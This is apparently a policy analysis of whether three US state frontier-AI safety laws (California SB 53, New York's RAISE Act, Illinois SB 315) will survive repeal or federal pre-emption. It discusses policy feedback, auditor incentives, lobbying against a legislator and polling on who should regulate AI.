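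Laws that give everyone a small benefit are less likely to last. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik examines why some American reforms survived and others did not. In 1986, Congress lowered tax rates and closed many loopholes. The public gained a little from the simpler system, but no strong group formed to defend it, and over the following years lobbyists won new tax breaks. Airline deregulation lasted better because airlines rebuilt their businesses around the freedom to choose routes and fares, and Congress abolished the agency that had controlled them, which made the old system hard to restore.

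AI safety rules look more like the tax reform. Their main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, is invisible and spread across everyone, while a few rich companies bear most of the direct costs. Feedback can therefore work against such a law by giving opponents a reason to organise. Colorado postponed its AI law before it took effect, when companies could already foresee their costs but the people it would protect had not yet benefited.

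Thermostatic opinion and policy feedback can operate together. After a safety law passes, most of its supporters may feel that the problem is being handled and turn to other issues. The law's survival then depends on whether anyone with time and money still has a reason to defend it.

### Three state safety laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of the most advanced AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main duties. The last two columns of the table are judgements based on those duties.

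| Law | Main duties | Who gains from keeping it? | Who would notice its repeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Employees who report dangers, outside researchers | Employees and researchers |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | State officials who need early warning | Officials and researchers |
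| SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 | Auditing firms | Auditing firms, as soon as they lost contracts |

All three laws benefit the public if they prevent a disaster, but ordinary voters would have no direct way to notice if any of them were no longer in force. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 give some people a strong personal stake in keeping that law, though probably too few to influence an election.

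SB 315 has the best chance of creating its own defenders, because repeal would cost auditing firms money once they have hired staff and signed contracts. The law also fits what voters say they want. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, more than any other option. But auditors can want the law to continue without wanting it to be strict. If the companies choose and pay them, an auditor who finds fault too often could lose business. The law is also most vulnerable before 2028, because auditors will have little to lose from repeal until then.

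Companies that already comply may not fight hard for repeal. They have already written a safety framework, and they may want their rivals to face the same duties. The three laws also overlap, so opponents would gain less by repealing only one. If New York repealed the RAISE Act, a developer would still have to publish a framework for California and Illinois. New York would mainly lose its faster incident reports and its own power to impose fines.

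Opponents of New York's RAISE Act quickly targeted Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote it. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in a June congressional primary. Bores lost, although Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. His loss doesn't clearly show that voters rejected the law, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. But the spending against Bores may still discourage legislators in other states from sponsoring similar bills.

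### Could Congress override them?

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is a bigger threat than repeal because it could remove all three at once. Having several state laws protects against repeal in any one state, but it also gives companies a reason to ask for a single set of national rules, which is what Leading the Future wants.

The most direct attempt to restrict state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision against them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit may make other states more cautious.

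A federal safety law might also pre-empt state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Public First, one of the best-funded defenders of state safety laws, depends heavily on Anthropic's money, so it might accept a federal law that replaced those laws.

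Many voters might accept that too. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were unsure. Democrats and Republicans were equally unlikely to choose the states. The pollsters did not mention overriding existing laws, and people can want Congress to lead but also want to keep their state's law until it does. Still, an appeal to states' rights probably wouldn't rally many people to defend SB 53.

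The effect on opinion would depend on what people thought Congress had done. If Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing them, the thermostatic model predicts stronger demand for regulation, provided people heard about it. If it replaced them with weaker rules and called the result a national AI safety law, many voters might wrongly think they had more protection than before, and demand would then fall.
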